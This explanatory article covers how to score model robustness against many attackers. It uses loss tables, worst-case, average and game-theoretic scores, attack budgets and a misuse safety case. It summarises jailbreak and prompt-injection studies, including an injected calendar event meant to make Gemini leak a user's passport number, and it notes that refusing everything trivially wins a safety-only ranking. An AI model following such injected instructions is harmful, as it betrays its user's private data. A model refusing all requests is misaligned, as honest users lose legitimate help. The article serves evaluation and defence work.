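# How to Define a Model's Robustness When It Faces Many Attackers

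## What does it mean to score a model against many attackers?

Robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep behaving as its developers intend when someone tries to make it fail. For an image classifier, failure usually means mislabeling a picture that someone has subtly altered. For a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, it may mean a jailbreak, in which a user gets the model to answer a request it should refuse. It may also mean a prompt injection, in which instructions that an outsider planted in an email, file or web page redirect the model against its user. Researchers measure robustness by attacking the model many times and recording the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or test cases on which the model fails.

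That procedure yields one number for one attacker. A deployed model faces many attackers and can resist some but fail badly against others, so a single robustness score requires a rule for combining the numbers. The simplest rule is to report the result against the worst attacker. Another is to average over the attackers that the model will probably meet. A third, from game theory, is a weighted average whose weights are based on how attackers would behave if they and the defender both played as well as possible. These rules can rank the same models differently, even with only three models and two attackers.

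### Why one test says little

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences for language models. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but attackers adapted to each defence reached success rates above 90% against most of the 12. Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, had let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark. An adaptive search raised the attack success rate above 95% against both, although the defences themselves had not changed.

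More testing with the same attacker does not fix this. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran 46,956 attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with a family of fixed templates and confirmed 80 jailbreaks, a rate of 0.17%. An attacker that revised its requests based on the model's replies succeeded on 667 of 7,826 attempts, or 8.52%. The larger sample gives a precise estimate of the first rate but can't be used to estimate the second, which is fifty times higher.

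### Attacks, attackers and populations

A score has to distinguish attacks, attackers and attacker populations, which everyday usage conflates. An attack is one concrete attempt, such as a single input. An attacker is a person, program or policy that produces attacks and may adapt them to the model. An attacker population is the set of attackers under consideration, with or without weights for how common each one is. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make similar distinctions for image classifiers between the space of alterations open to an attacker, the procedure that searches that space for an alteration that works, and the set of all such spaces that a defender has to worry about. They point out that most defences in that field cover one narrow space, and that an attacker gets past them by working in a different one.

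*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count attempts, so a participant who made a thousand attempts counts a thousand times as much as one who made one. A small number of skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results, and a different group of 464 would probably have produced different rates. The order of the models seems more reliable than the rates, because most models drew a similar number of participants (130 to 160) and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between a model's success rate and how many people had attacked it.

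They also replayed the same 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest model by a wide margin against live participants, but on the replay it failed 45% of the time, less often than Alibaba's Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). This may be partly because live participants can adapt their attacks to the model in front of them. The make-up of the set also matters, since most of the stored attacks had first succeeded against the less robust models. A score against a collection of attacks therefore measures something different from a score against the people who wrote them.

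Attacker populations also change over time, so a rate from one round of the competition describes only the attackers who took part in that round. The organisers have rerun the competition repeatedly, with rounds up to August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a newer model.

### The loss table

Write L(m,a) for the attack success rate of attacker a against model m. Setting out the models as rows and the attackers as columns gives a loss table. Here is a small invented one, in percent:

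| Model | Attacker a1 | Attacker a2 |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 10 | 60 |
| D2 | 70 | 20 |
| D3 | 45 | 45 |

D1 is hard for a1 and easy for a2. D2 has the opposite profile, and D3 is mediocre against both.

Real tables contain patterns like this. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaking (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), reports tests of 13 automated attackers against ten models released between 2023 and 2025. One attacker succeeded 68.5% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini and 27.0% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Another succeeded 9.0% of the time against o1-mini and 64.0% against Gemini.

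Every cell of a loss table needs the same judge before anyone combines the entries, because judges, whether people or programs, differ a great deal on whether an attack worked. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), one attack counted as successful in 144 of 150 cases under a judge that looked for refusal phrases, in 94 under a trained classifier, and in 4 under a third judge. The attack ranked first of eight under two of these judges and last under the other. Many of the apparent successes were replies that contained neither a refusal nor an answer.

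The comparison also needs a consistent unit and budget. An attacker has to succeed only once, as the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) stresses, so results depend heavily on how many tries the tester allows. In the prompt-injection competition, Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 0.5% of attempts, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios, about 35%. Both figures are legitimate attack success rates, the first per attempt and the second per scenario. Scores in a table can't be compared if some are per attempt and others are per scenario.

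### The game behind the table

A loss table is also a game in the technical sense, with a set of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff for every combination of strategies. The defender picks a row and the attackers' side picks a column. The game is zero-sum because the entry where they meet is both the defender's loss and the attackers' gain. This is a simplification, since real attackers spend time and money on attacks and have their own aims, and a success worth little to an attacker may be very damaging to the defender.

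Researchers already treat attack testing, or red-teaming, in these terms. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), an attacker writes a prompt, a defender replies, and a scoring model rates the exchange from −1 to 1. Training pushes the defender towards higher ratings and the attacker towards lower ones.

An empirical game is one whose payoffs come from running strategies against each other, not from rules that can be written down in advance. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey the method, which economists and computer scientists first applied to auctions and markets. They warn that an empirical game usually covers only some of the strategies available to the players, and that its payoffs have sampling error. Both warnings also apply to a table of attack success rates.

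A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. In the invented table, the attackers' best response to D1 is a2, which succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 10% for a1. If the attackers settle on a2, the defender's best response is D2, which cuts the success rate to 20%. The attackers then do best with a1, which succeeds 70% of the time against D2, and the defender's best response to a1 is D1, so the cycle repeats. D3 isn't stable either, because although both attackers succeed against it 45% of the time, a defender who knew which one was coming would switch to D1 for a1 or D2 for a2.

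Wellman and colleagues measure how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium by regret, the most that a player could gain by switching while the opponent keeps the same strategy. When D1 faces a2, the defender's regret is 40 points (from 60 down to 20) and the attackers' is zero. In this table, every pairing of one model with one attacker gives at least one player positive regret.

Mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over strategies, remove this problem. Suppose the defender tosses a fair coin for each request and sends it to D1 or D2. Attacker a1 then succeeds (10 + 70)/2 = 40% of the time, and a2 succeeds (60 + 20)/2 = 40% of the time, so the attackers gain nothing by preferring one to the other. Suppose also that the attackers use a1 with probability 0.4 and a2 with probability 0.6, the probabilities that make D1 and D2 equally good for the defender. Neither side can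 now do better by changing only its own strategy. A pair of strategies with this property is called a Nash equilibrium.

In symbols, let L(d,q) be the average success rate when the defender plays the mixture d and the attackers play the mixture q. The pair (d*, q*) is an equilibrium if, for every attacker a and every model m,

L(d*, a) ≤ L(d*, q*) ≤ L(m, q*).

The left-hand inequality means that no attacker beats the defender's mixture at more than the equilibrium rate, and the right-hand one means that no model gets below that rate against the attackers' mixture. In the example, the middle term is 40. Both attackers score 40 against the coin toss, while D1, D2 and D3 lose 40, 40 and 45 against q* = (0.4, 0.6). John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has such a pair of mixtures, and that the middle term, called the value of the game,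 is the same at every equilibrium.

Equilibrium in this game concerns only safety. *Chasing Moving Targets* contains a theorem that a defender at equilibrium gives a safe reply to every prompt. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) points out that a defender can easily reach equilibrium by refusing everything, at least in a game made up only of malicious requests. Its failure rate is then zero against every attacker, which no strategy can beat. If such a model were added to the invented table, its row would be 0, 0, and it would rank ahead of the others under any sensible way of combining the columns. Attack success rates can rank models fairly only when the models are about equally useful to honest users, or when the tester measures usefulness separately.

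### Three scores from one table

The worst-case score of a model is its highest entry:

W(m) = max over a of L(m,a).

The expected score is an average, with a weight p(a) for how often the tester expects each attacker. The weights are never negative and add up to one:

E(m) = sum over a of p(a) × L(m,a).

The equilibrium score is the model's average loss against the attackers' side of the Nash equilibrium:

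N(m) = sum over a of q*(a) × L(m,a).

W and E are familiar in research on image classifiers, where *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) defines both as error measures. N has the same form as E but gets its weights from a different source. The weights p in E are a claim about which attackers exist and how active they are. The weights q* in N are calculated from the loss table, so adding or removing a model can change them even if every attacker behaves as before.

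For the expected score, suppose the tester thinks that a1 accounts for a fifth of attacks and a2 for the rest, so that p = (0.2, 0.8). D1 then scores 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 60 = 50. With q* = (0.4, 0.6) it scores 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40. The same arithmetic fills in the other rows:

| Model | Worst case W | Expected E, p = (0.2, 0.8) | Equilibrium N, q* = (0.4, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
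| D2 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| D3 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Best model | D3 | D2 | D1 and D2 tie |

D2 comes last under W and first under E, and D3 comes first under W and last under N. D1 doesn't win any column outright, but it would have the best expected score if the tester reversed the forecast to p = (0.8, 0.2), which gives expected scores of 20, 60 and 45 for D1, D2 and D3. So each of the three models is the most robust under some reasonable-looking choice of score.

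No forecast makes D3 the best model on average. D1 scores 40 or less when a1 carries at least 40% of the weight, and D2 scores 40 or less when a1 carries at most 40%. D3 wins only for a tester who judges each row by its worst entry and ignores how likely that entry is.

The same reversal turns up in Xu and colleagues' measurements. Averaged over all 13 attackers, o1-mini has the lowest attack success rate of the ten models, at 16.8%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 23.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 23.6%. On the worst single attacker, Gemini is the best of the ten at 64.0%, followed by o1-mini at 68.5%, while Claude is at 79.5%. Xu and colleagues put o1-mini at the frontier of robustness because of its average. That average is an expected score that weights all 13 attackers equally, so it assumes a specific population, and it's hard to believe that real attackers divide themselves evenly among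 13 published methods.

### When the choice makes no difference

If every column of the table ranks the models in the same order, all three definitions (W, E and N) give that order too.

To see why, suppose every attacker succeeds less often against m than against m′, so L(m,a) < L(m′,a) for every a. Multiplying each inequality by the attacker's weight and adding them up gives E(m) < E(m′), whatever the weights are. Since q* is one such set of weights, N(m) < N(m′) too. For the worst case, let a be the attacker that does best against m. Then W(m) = L(m,a) < L(m′,a) ≤ W(m′). If some attacker does equally well against both models, W can tie even when E differs. For example, models with rows (10, 60) and (20, 60) have the same W, but their E differs as long as a1 has any weight.

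Two of the definitions can therefore rank two models in opposite orders only if one attacker does better against the first model and another attacker does better against the second. In the invented table, D2 is the weakest model against a1 and D1 is the weakest against a2. Even then, the definitions may still agree. With equal weights on a1 and a2, D1 beats D2 on both the average (35 to 45) and the worst case (60 to 70), where lower is better.

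Franco's study contains a real table with no crossing. Three Claude models faced both an attacker that searches adaptively and one that makes a single persuasive attempt:

| Model | Adaptive search | Single attempt | Worst case W | Average, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 5.02 | 0.42 | 5.02 | 2.72 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.52 | 3.00 | 8.52 | 5.76 |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.75 | 7.63 | 8.75 | 8.19 |

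The equilibrium score adds nothing here. Fable 5 has the lowest entry in both columns, so the defender would always choose it, and the attackers' best response is to search every time. All the weight in q* therefore falls on the search column, and N equals W. Franco used a different language model to drive the attacks on Fable 5.1, in the last row, so the attacker is not quite constant within each column. This matters most for the 0.23-point gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 under search, which a small change in the attacker's strength could close or reverse.

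Models can rank in the same order against attackers of very different skill. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) attacked four models using random automated search and search steered by experts. They counted universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that worked more than 75% of the time in at least one dangerous domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Random search over 1,000 candidates found 63 against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experts, with only 500 candidates, found 385 and 231. Neither approach found any against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For the two weaker models, success rates by domain were similarly ordered under the two approaches (a rank correlation of 0.93), and Timm and colleagues conclude that the experts were improving attacks on the same weaknesses. A defender choosing among these four models would therefore not need to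 settle on a definition of robustness first. But the study covered a narrow population of attackers. It left out those that adapt step by step to the model they are attacking, which are the most likely to find a different weakness in each model.

Whether the columns cross also depends on how the tester divides up the population. Franco's columns are methods of attack. If the same results are sorted by topic instead, the models' order changes from one column to the next. Fable 5, the most robust of the three models overall, was the worst on misinformation. On child safety requests, Fable 5.1 did marginally better than Fable 5 (5.02% against 5.15%), despite coming last on both methods. If attackers are defined by their aim instead of their technique, these three models have no common order, and the choice between W, E and N matters again.

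## Should robustness mean the result against the worst attacker?

Security researchers usually say yes, because an attacker who has studied a defence won't pick a method at random. An attacker who knew the numbers in the invented table would use a2 against D1, so on this view D1's score is 60, and its good result against a1 doesn't affect that score. This argument depends on the attacker moving after the defender and being able to work out which method is best.

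### From Kerckhoffs to adaptive testing

The idea comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher must stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues apply the same rule to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They allow the defender a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A fresh random number for each input meets both conditions. With the coin-toss defence from the invented table, the attacker would know that half of all requests go to D1, but not where the next one will go.

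They also explain why random testing can't substitute for an attacker. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, but an attacker searching for that failure may well find it.

An adaptive attacker designs the attack after studying the defence, and so approximates a best response to it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used adaptive attacks against nine image-classifier defences. A leading machine learning conference had just accepted all nine, and their designers claimed robustness even to attackers with full access to the model. The attacks defeated six completely and one partly. Those seven had disrupted the standard attacks' search for errors without removing the errors. The other two were as robust as claimed, but their accuracies under attack were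 only 47% and 15%. Athalye and colleagues also state the asymmetry behind this approach, which is that one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack works.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attackers rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still circumvented 13 recent defences, almost all of which had passed such a test. Often the designers had reused an attack tailored to an earlier defence. No single strategy would have beaten all 13, so a worst case calculated from a standard list of attackers may be too mild, because the list may not include the best attack on a new defence.

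Nasr and colleagues' re-test of 12 language-model defences ended in the same way, with success rates jumping once the attackers adapted.

The size of the jump depends on the attackers as well as the defences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) takes the best attacker against each of several defences and averages the results. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average rises from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, it rises by 11.5 points. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), adaptive attackers compromised two kinds of web agent about 92% of the time on average across ten or eleven defences. The best defence for one kind still let through 74.1% of attacks, and the best for the other let through 69.8%.

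In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of adaptive attack. A person tailors the first kind to the defence beforehand, while the second kind also adjusts to the target's responses as it runs. They argue that a defence is trustworthy only if someone has tested it against an optimal adversary. That is a fair ideal, but a tester can rarely know that an attacker is optimal.

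### Two quantities called the worst case

When a model faces several attackers on the same test cases, "the worst case" could mean the worst single attacker over the whole set or the worst attacker for each case separately. Papers often don't specify which, and the two results can differ greatly.

Let f(m,a,x) be 1 if attacker a makes model m fail on test case x, and 0 otherwise. The table entry L(m,a) is the average of f over the test cases. The worst-case score W takes that average first and the maximum second:

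W(m) = max over a of [average over x of f(m,a,x)].

Reversing the order gives the share of cases on which at least one attacker succeeds. Call it V:

V(m) = average over x of [max over a of f(m,a,x)].

V is never smaller than W. For any attacker a and any case x, f(m,a,x) can't exceed the highest value that any attacker gets on x, so averaging over the cases gives L(m,a) ≤ V(m). This holds for the attacker with the highest success rate too, so W(m) ≤ V(m). V and W are equal only if one attacker succeeds on every case where any attacker does. V also can't exceed 100% or the sum of the entries in the row, and it reaches that sum when no two attackers succeed on the same case.

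In the running table, D3 has an entry of 45 for each attacker. If a1 and a2 succeed on the same cases, V is 45. If they never succeed on the same case, V is 90. If their successes are statistically independent, both fail on 0.55 × 0.55 = 30% of cases, and V is about 70. The other models have less room to move:

| Model | W | V, full overlap | V, independent | V, no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
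| D1 | 60 | 60 | 64 | 70 |
| D2 | 70 | 70 | 76 | 90 |
| D3 | 45 | 45 | 70 | 90 |

D3 has by far the best worst-case score under W. Under V, it falls behind D1, which ranks first, if the two attackers' successes are independent, and it ties for last if those successes don't overlap. The loss table isn't enough to determine the ranking under V, because V depends on which cases each attacker won, and papers that report only success rates don't include that information.

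Whether V or W is appropriate depends on what the attacker can see. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot reads each reply and can switch methods until one works, which is close to V. Someone who plants instructions in an email may get a single try, with no view of the rest of the conversation, and has to choose the method that works most often, which is W. V also involves more effort, since trying both methods on a case may take twice as many attempts.

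Carlini and colleagues recommend V for image classifiers, although they note that the worst single attack often comes very close to it in practice. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built a public leaderboard, *RobustBench*, on the same principle. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the earlier ones, and counts an image as lost if any attack succeeds. Croce and colleagues also repeat a criticism of an older benchmark, DEEPSEC, for averaging over attacks instead.

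For the three leading models in their paper, another group's extra attack lowered the accuracy by at most 0.06 percentage points, from 64.64% to 64.58%. The list of attackers therefore looks nearly complete for the narrow problem where attackers may change each pixel only slightly. But Croce and colleagues excluded several types of model on which the standard attacks are unreliable, including randomised ones. Attackers on language models also differ from one another much more than these four do, so it would be risky to assume W and V are close for language models.

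### The Gemini evaluation

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) includes loss tables in which the attackers had adapted to the defence in each row. The Google DeepMind team tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 Flash, each against three automated attackers. In the simulated task, a user asks for a summary of a calendar event that contains an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds if the model passes on the user's passport number.

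Each attacker produced several candidate injections, and Shi and colleagues scored the attacker by its single best injection over a held-out set of invented conversations. The attacker didn't know the passport number or the conversation in advance, so one injection had to work across many contexts. The highest entry in a row is therefore W, not V.

Every attacker ran twice. In the non-adaptive run it developed its injections against the undefended model, and in the adaptive run it developed them with the defence in place. These are the highest success rates, in percent:

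| Defence | Non-adaptive, worst of 3 | Adaptive, worst of 3 | Worst of all 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of attacks in the prompt | 67.6 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| Spotlighting (marking untrusted text) | 75.2 | 82.4 | 82.4 |
| Paraphrasing untrusted text | 77.4 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| Warning after the untrusted text | 5.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Filter for improbable text | 99.8 | 75.0 | 99.8 |
| Self-reflection | 44.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
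| Classifier that reads the retrieved data | 68.2 | 14.8 | 68.2 |
| Classifier that reads the user's request | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

In 16 of the 24 pairings of a defence with an attacker, the adaptive version did at least as well as the non-adaptive one. It did worse in the other eight, which matters for two of the defences in the table. Against the classifier that reads retrieved data, the adaptive attackers reached at most 14.8%, while a non-adaptive one reached 68.2%. Shi and colleagues suspect that a defended model can give an attacker's search a poor signal and still be vulnerable. Because adapting an attacker doesn't guarantee the strongest attack, they advise testers who want the maximum to include both kinds.

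The underlying rates also limit V, if each attacker uses only its best injection in each run and all six are tried on the same conversations. Against the classifier that reads the user's request, the six rates add up to 4.4%, so V is between 3.0% and 4.4%. Against the warning, V is between 10.8% and 26.4%, so that classifier beats the warning under either definition. The order of self-reflection and the other classifier is less certain, because their W scores are 66.2% and 68.2%, and each one's V could be anywhere from its W score to 100%.

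I would not take the low scores as a recommendation of either defence, at least in general.

The warning tells the model not to reveal private information, so it would also stop a user from sharing that information with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues think the warning and the classifiers are probably too specialized for this simple setting and may do worse against attacks that take several steps.

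The team then trained Gemini 2.5 to resist such injections. On 1,799 stored prompts from attacks on Gemini 2.0, the success rate dropped from 92% for the old model to 18% for the new one. New attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 succeeded up to 94.6% of the time. The test sets differed, so adaptation doesn't explain the whole gap between 18% and 94.6%, but Shi and colleagues say they would have overrated the model if they had tested only the stored prompts.

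The calendar task also shows how much the choice between a maximum and an average matters. The three attackers succeeded 100%, 96.8% and 98.6% of the time against Gemini 2.0, and 94.6%, 59.6% and 0% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The average fell from 98.5% to 51.4%, but the maximum fell by only 5.4 points, so the training barely reduced the success rate of an attacker free to choose among the three. Adding the warning to the trained model lowered the success rate of the strongest of the three to 6.2%.

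### What a maximum leaves out

A measured worst case covers only the attackers that someone has tried. Adding an attacker can raise W but never lower it, so the published W is a lower bound on the true worst case. If a new attacker a3 succeeded 80% of the time against D3 and 30% of the time against the other two models, D3 would go from first place to last. A high W is therefore strong evidence that a model is weak, but a model may have a low W only because nobody has attacked it hard enough.

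That makes comparisons between papers unreliable, because a designer who stops attacking early gets a better score. Carlini and colleagues suggest checks such as doubling the length of the attacker's search. If the success rate rises, the original search was too short. Mathematical guarantees would provide a lower bound on robustness, but Croce and colleagues note that these often understate it considerably, and according to Shi and colleagues they exist only for small models in toy settings.

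A second problem is that the attackers can be too strong. If they can alter an image without limit, they can always succeed, for example by replacing it with a picture of something else. Carlini and colleagues therefore say that a test without such a limit should report how large an alteration the attacker needed, since the success rate should be 100% for every model.

The same difficulty arises with language models when attacks are measured by effort instead of alterations. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that complies with a harmful request at once and another that complies on the tenth attempt. If ten attempts are allowed, the attack success rate is 100% for both. In the paper's experiments, one attacker succeeded on 100% of cases against an 8-billion-parameter model and 99% against a model with half a billion parameters. Reaching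 a 50% success rate took 59.3 trillion arithmetic operations on the larger model and 20.0 trillion on the smaller one. This threefold difference doesn't measure resistance alone, because the count includes the attacked model's own computation, which grows with its size, and the larger model has 16 times as many parameters.

The third objection is that W ignores how often each attacker appears. Suppose that a2 makes 1% of attacks and a1 the rest. D1 then fails on 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 60 = 10.5% of them and D3 on 45%, yet D3 still scores better on W. A defender who chose by W would accept about four times as many successful attacks to guard against a2. That could make sense if a single success by a2 were catastrophic, but not if every success did the same modest harm.

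The usual answer is that attackers change their habits. If a2 works six times as often as a1 against D1, and attackers find out, a2's share won't stay at 1% for long. This argument is persuasive for jailbreaks that people can copy from a website, but weaker for methods that need rare skills or expensive equipment, and for attackers who never learn which model they are facing.

### A worst case within a budget

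The best reply to the second objection, and a partial reply to the third, is to limit what the attacker may spend. Let L(m,a,B) be the success rate of attacker a against model m when a can spend at most B on each test case. B may be a number of queries, an amount of computation or a sum of money. The budget-limited worst case is

W(m,B) = max over a of L(m,a,B).

The success rate can't fall as the attacker's budget B rises, because the attacker doesn't have to use all of it. We can also measure the smallest B at which the success rate reaches some threshold, such as 50%. Ehghaghi and colleagues compare this budget, the cost to break, with the "work factor" of classical security, which is the effort an adversary needs to get in.

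Suppose a1 costs $1 per case in the invented table and a2 costs $50. An attacker with a budget of $10 can afford only a1, so the worst-case scores of D1, D2 and D3 are 10, 70 and 45, and D1 is the most robust. An attacker with a budget of $100 can use either, so the scores are 60, 70 and 45, and D3 is the most robust. A claim about which model has the better worst case is therefore incomplete unless it states the budget.

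The Gemini tables list the number of queries behind each result, and this number matters much more for some defences than for others. Against spotlighting, an attacker reached 82.2% with 1,080 queries, and the best result with any number of queries was 82.4%. Against self-reflection, the best recorded result within 2,000 queries was 18.0%, but an attacker that used about 50,000 reached 66.2%. (Each count is the number of queries an attacker had used when it found its best injection, so it may have found a slightly worse one earlier.) Shi and colleagues estimate that a highly successful injection against the undefended model costs less than $10.

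Ehghaghi and colleagues measured computation for two versions of Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, one of which had extra safety training. Both have the same number of parameters, so size doesn't distort the comparison. Each cell gives the success rate within ten steps, followed by the trillions of operations needed to reach 50%:

| Model | Gradient-based attacker | Iterative attacker | Template attacker |
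|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36%; never reached | 98%; 31.3 | 86%; 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67%; 189.0 | 75%; 44.8 | 83%; 24.5 |

Safety training lowered the highest success rate of any attacker from 98% to 83%, but it raised the lowest cost of reaching a 50% success rate by only 16%, from 21.2 to 24.5. For the original model, the attacker with the highest success rate is not the one that reaches 50% at the lowest cost, so which attacker is worst depends on the budget. The training made the model more vulnerable to the gradient-based attacker, but reaching 50% with that attacker remained by far the most expensive option.

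Other evaluations from 2026 report how many attempts or dollars an attacker needs. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per case by the success rate. If an attacker averages nine attempts per case and succeeds on 45% of cases, each success takes 9/0.45 = 20 attempts. Dividing by the same figure for the undefended model shows how many times more effort a success takes with the defence. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes Budget@τ, the predicted number of attempts needed to succeed on a share τ of harmful requests. A tester estimates it by extrapolating from a small number of attempts, which saves money but relies on the fitted curve holding at untested budgets.

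Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They give only a minimum cost for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where the search found none. A standard rule of thumb explains such a minimum. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, the true success rate is probably below 0.3%, so an attacker should expect to test more than 300 candidates, and perhaps vastly more, to find one that works.

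These prices are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. Timm and colleagues assume the attacker already has their tools, and their study doesn't include adaptive attackers, which cost more to run. Adaptive search got some requests past Fable 5 in Franco's tests, but a single success is much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak.

Setting the budget also takes judgement. Carlini and colleagues remark that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of a standard search but not 1,000, so a tester who stops at 100 is applying a limit that few attackers would face. Reuse is harder to account for. A jailbreak that costs $278 to find and then works for 10,000 people has cost less than three cents per user, which a budget per test case would miss. For attacks that spread, the relevant budget is what the best-funded attacker would pay to find the method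 once.

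## Should robustness mean the average over the attackers one expects?

A company that runs a chatbot for a year will want to know how many attacks are likely to succeed and how much damage they will do. Unlike a worst-case score, the expected score can provide this information if its weights describe the attackers the company will actually meet.

### From an average to an estimate of harm

The expected score E(m) is the share of all attacks that succeed against model m. To turn it into an estimate of harm, replace each weight p(a) with n(a), the number of attempts that attacker a makes in a year, and multiply by h(a), the average harm of one success:

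R(m) = sum over a of n(a) × L(m,a) × h(a).

Suppose attacker a1 in the invented table stands for amateurs, who make 900 attempts a year and do $1,000 of damage per success. Attacker a2 stands for professionals, who make 100 attempts a year and do $20,000 of damage per success.

| Model | Successes per year | Damage by a1 | Damage by a2 | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 150 | $90,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,290,000 |
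| D2 | 650 | $630,000 | $400,000 | $1,030,000 |
| D3 | 450 | $405,000 | $900,000 | $1,305,000 |

D1 allows by far the fewest successes, but D2 has the lowest damage. The professionals make a tenth of the attempts, yet they would do 69% of the damage if every attempt succeeded, and this share determines the ranking by damage.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies a formula of this kind to nine types of AI-assisted cyberattack. The formula multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success, where success means completing a whole cyberattack. Murray and colleagues assume that the attackers already have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, so their model doesn't show how much a more robust AI would help.

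Harm also depends on whether anyone acts on what the model tells them. In *Expected Harm*, Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026) weight the severity of a jailbreak by the likelihood that someone would carry out the harm, which they estimate from the resources it would take. They found that leading models refuse unlikely, resource-intensive misuse more firmly than likely misuse that takes few resources. A test that treats all harmful requests as equally likely would therefore make these models look safer than they are.

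### A safety case built on an average

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. In the paper, a novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

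The developer first measures the effort needed to evade the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to harm, and red-teamers try to get the protected assistant to fulfil them. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. Each red-teamer's results form a curve relating time spent evading the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

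Banning red-teamers would interrupt their work, so the developer instead adds time to their totals whenever a real user would have lost an account. A separate team tries to get around the identity checks to estimate how much time to add. The developer then combines the curves and extends them to longer periods.

The next step turns effort into risk. Let n be the number of attempts per year, h the harm of one success, f(t) the distribution of the time that novices spend on an attempt, and s(t) the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The expected harm per year is

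R = n × h × ∫ s(t) f(t) dt.

This is an expected score over attackers who differ in persistence. The distribution f(t) gives the weights, and s(t) replaces the entries in the loss table.

Safeguards lower s(t) by using up the attacker's time. Say that a novice can use the answers to ten requests a day, and that evading the safeguards takes 0.2 days per request. Without safeguards, 300 requests take 30 days. With them, the same requests take 30 + 60 = 90 days, so a novice needs 90 days to reach the chance of success that 30 days would otherwise have given. Here is an invented example with two lengths of attempt:

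| Length of attempt | Share of attempts | Success without the assistant | Success with unprotected assistant | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 80% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 90 days | 20% | 3% | 20% | 5% |
| Successes per 100 attempts | | 1.0 | 8.0 | 1.8 |

The developer finally subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant. In this example, the unprotected assistant adds 7.0 successes per 100 attempts and the protected one adds 0.8. (The formula that Clymer and colleagues print for the risk without the assistant contains the success curve of the unprotected one, apparently by mistake.)

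Several choices are meant to make the estimate too high rather than too low. The red-teamers should be more skilled than novices on average, at least as well equipped, and free to start with the easiest requests. The developer uses an upper bound for the number of useful requests per day, and the experts are supposed to err on the high side with the other inputs. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but say that all of them can be made conservative.

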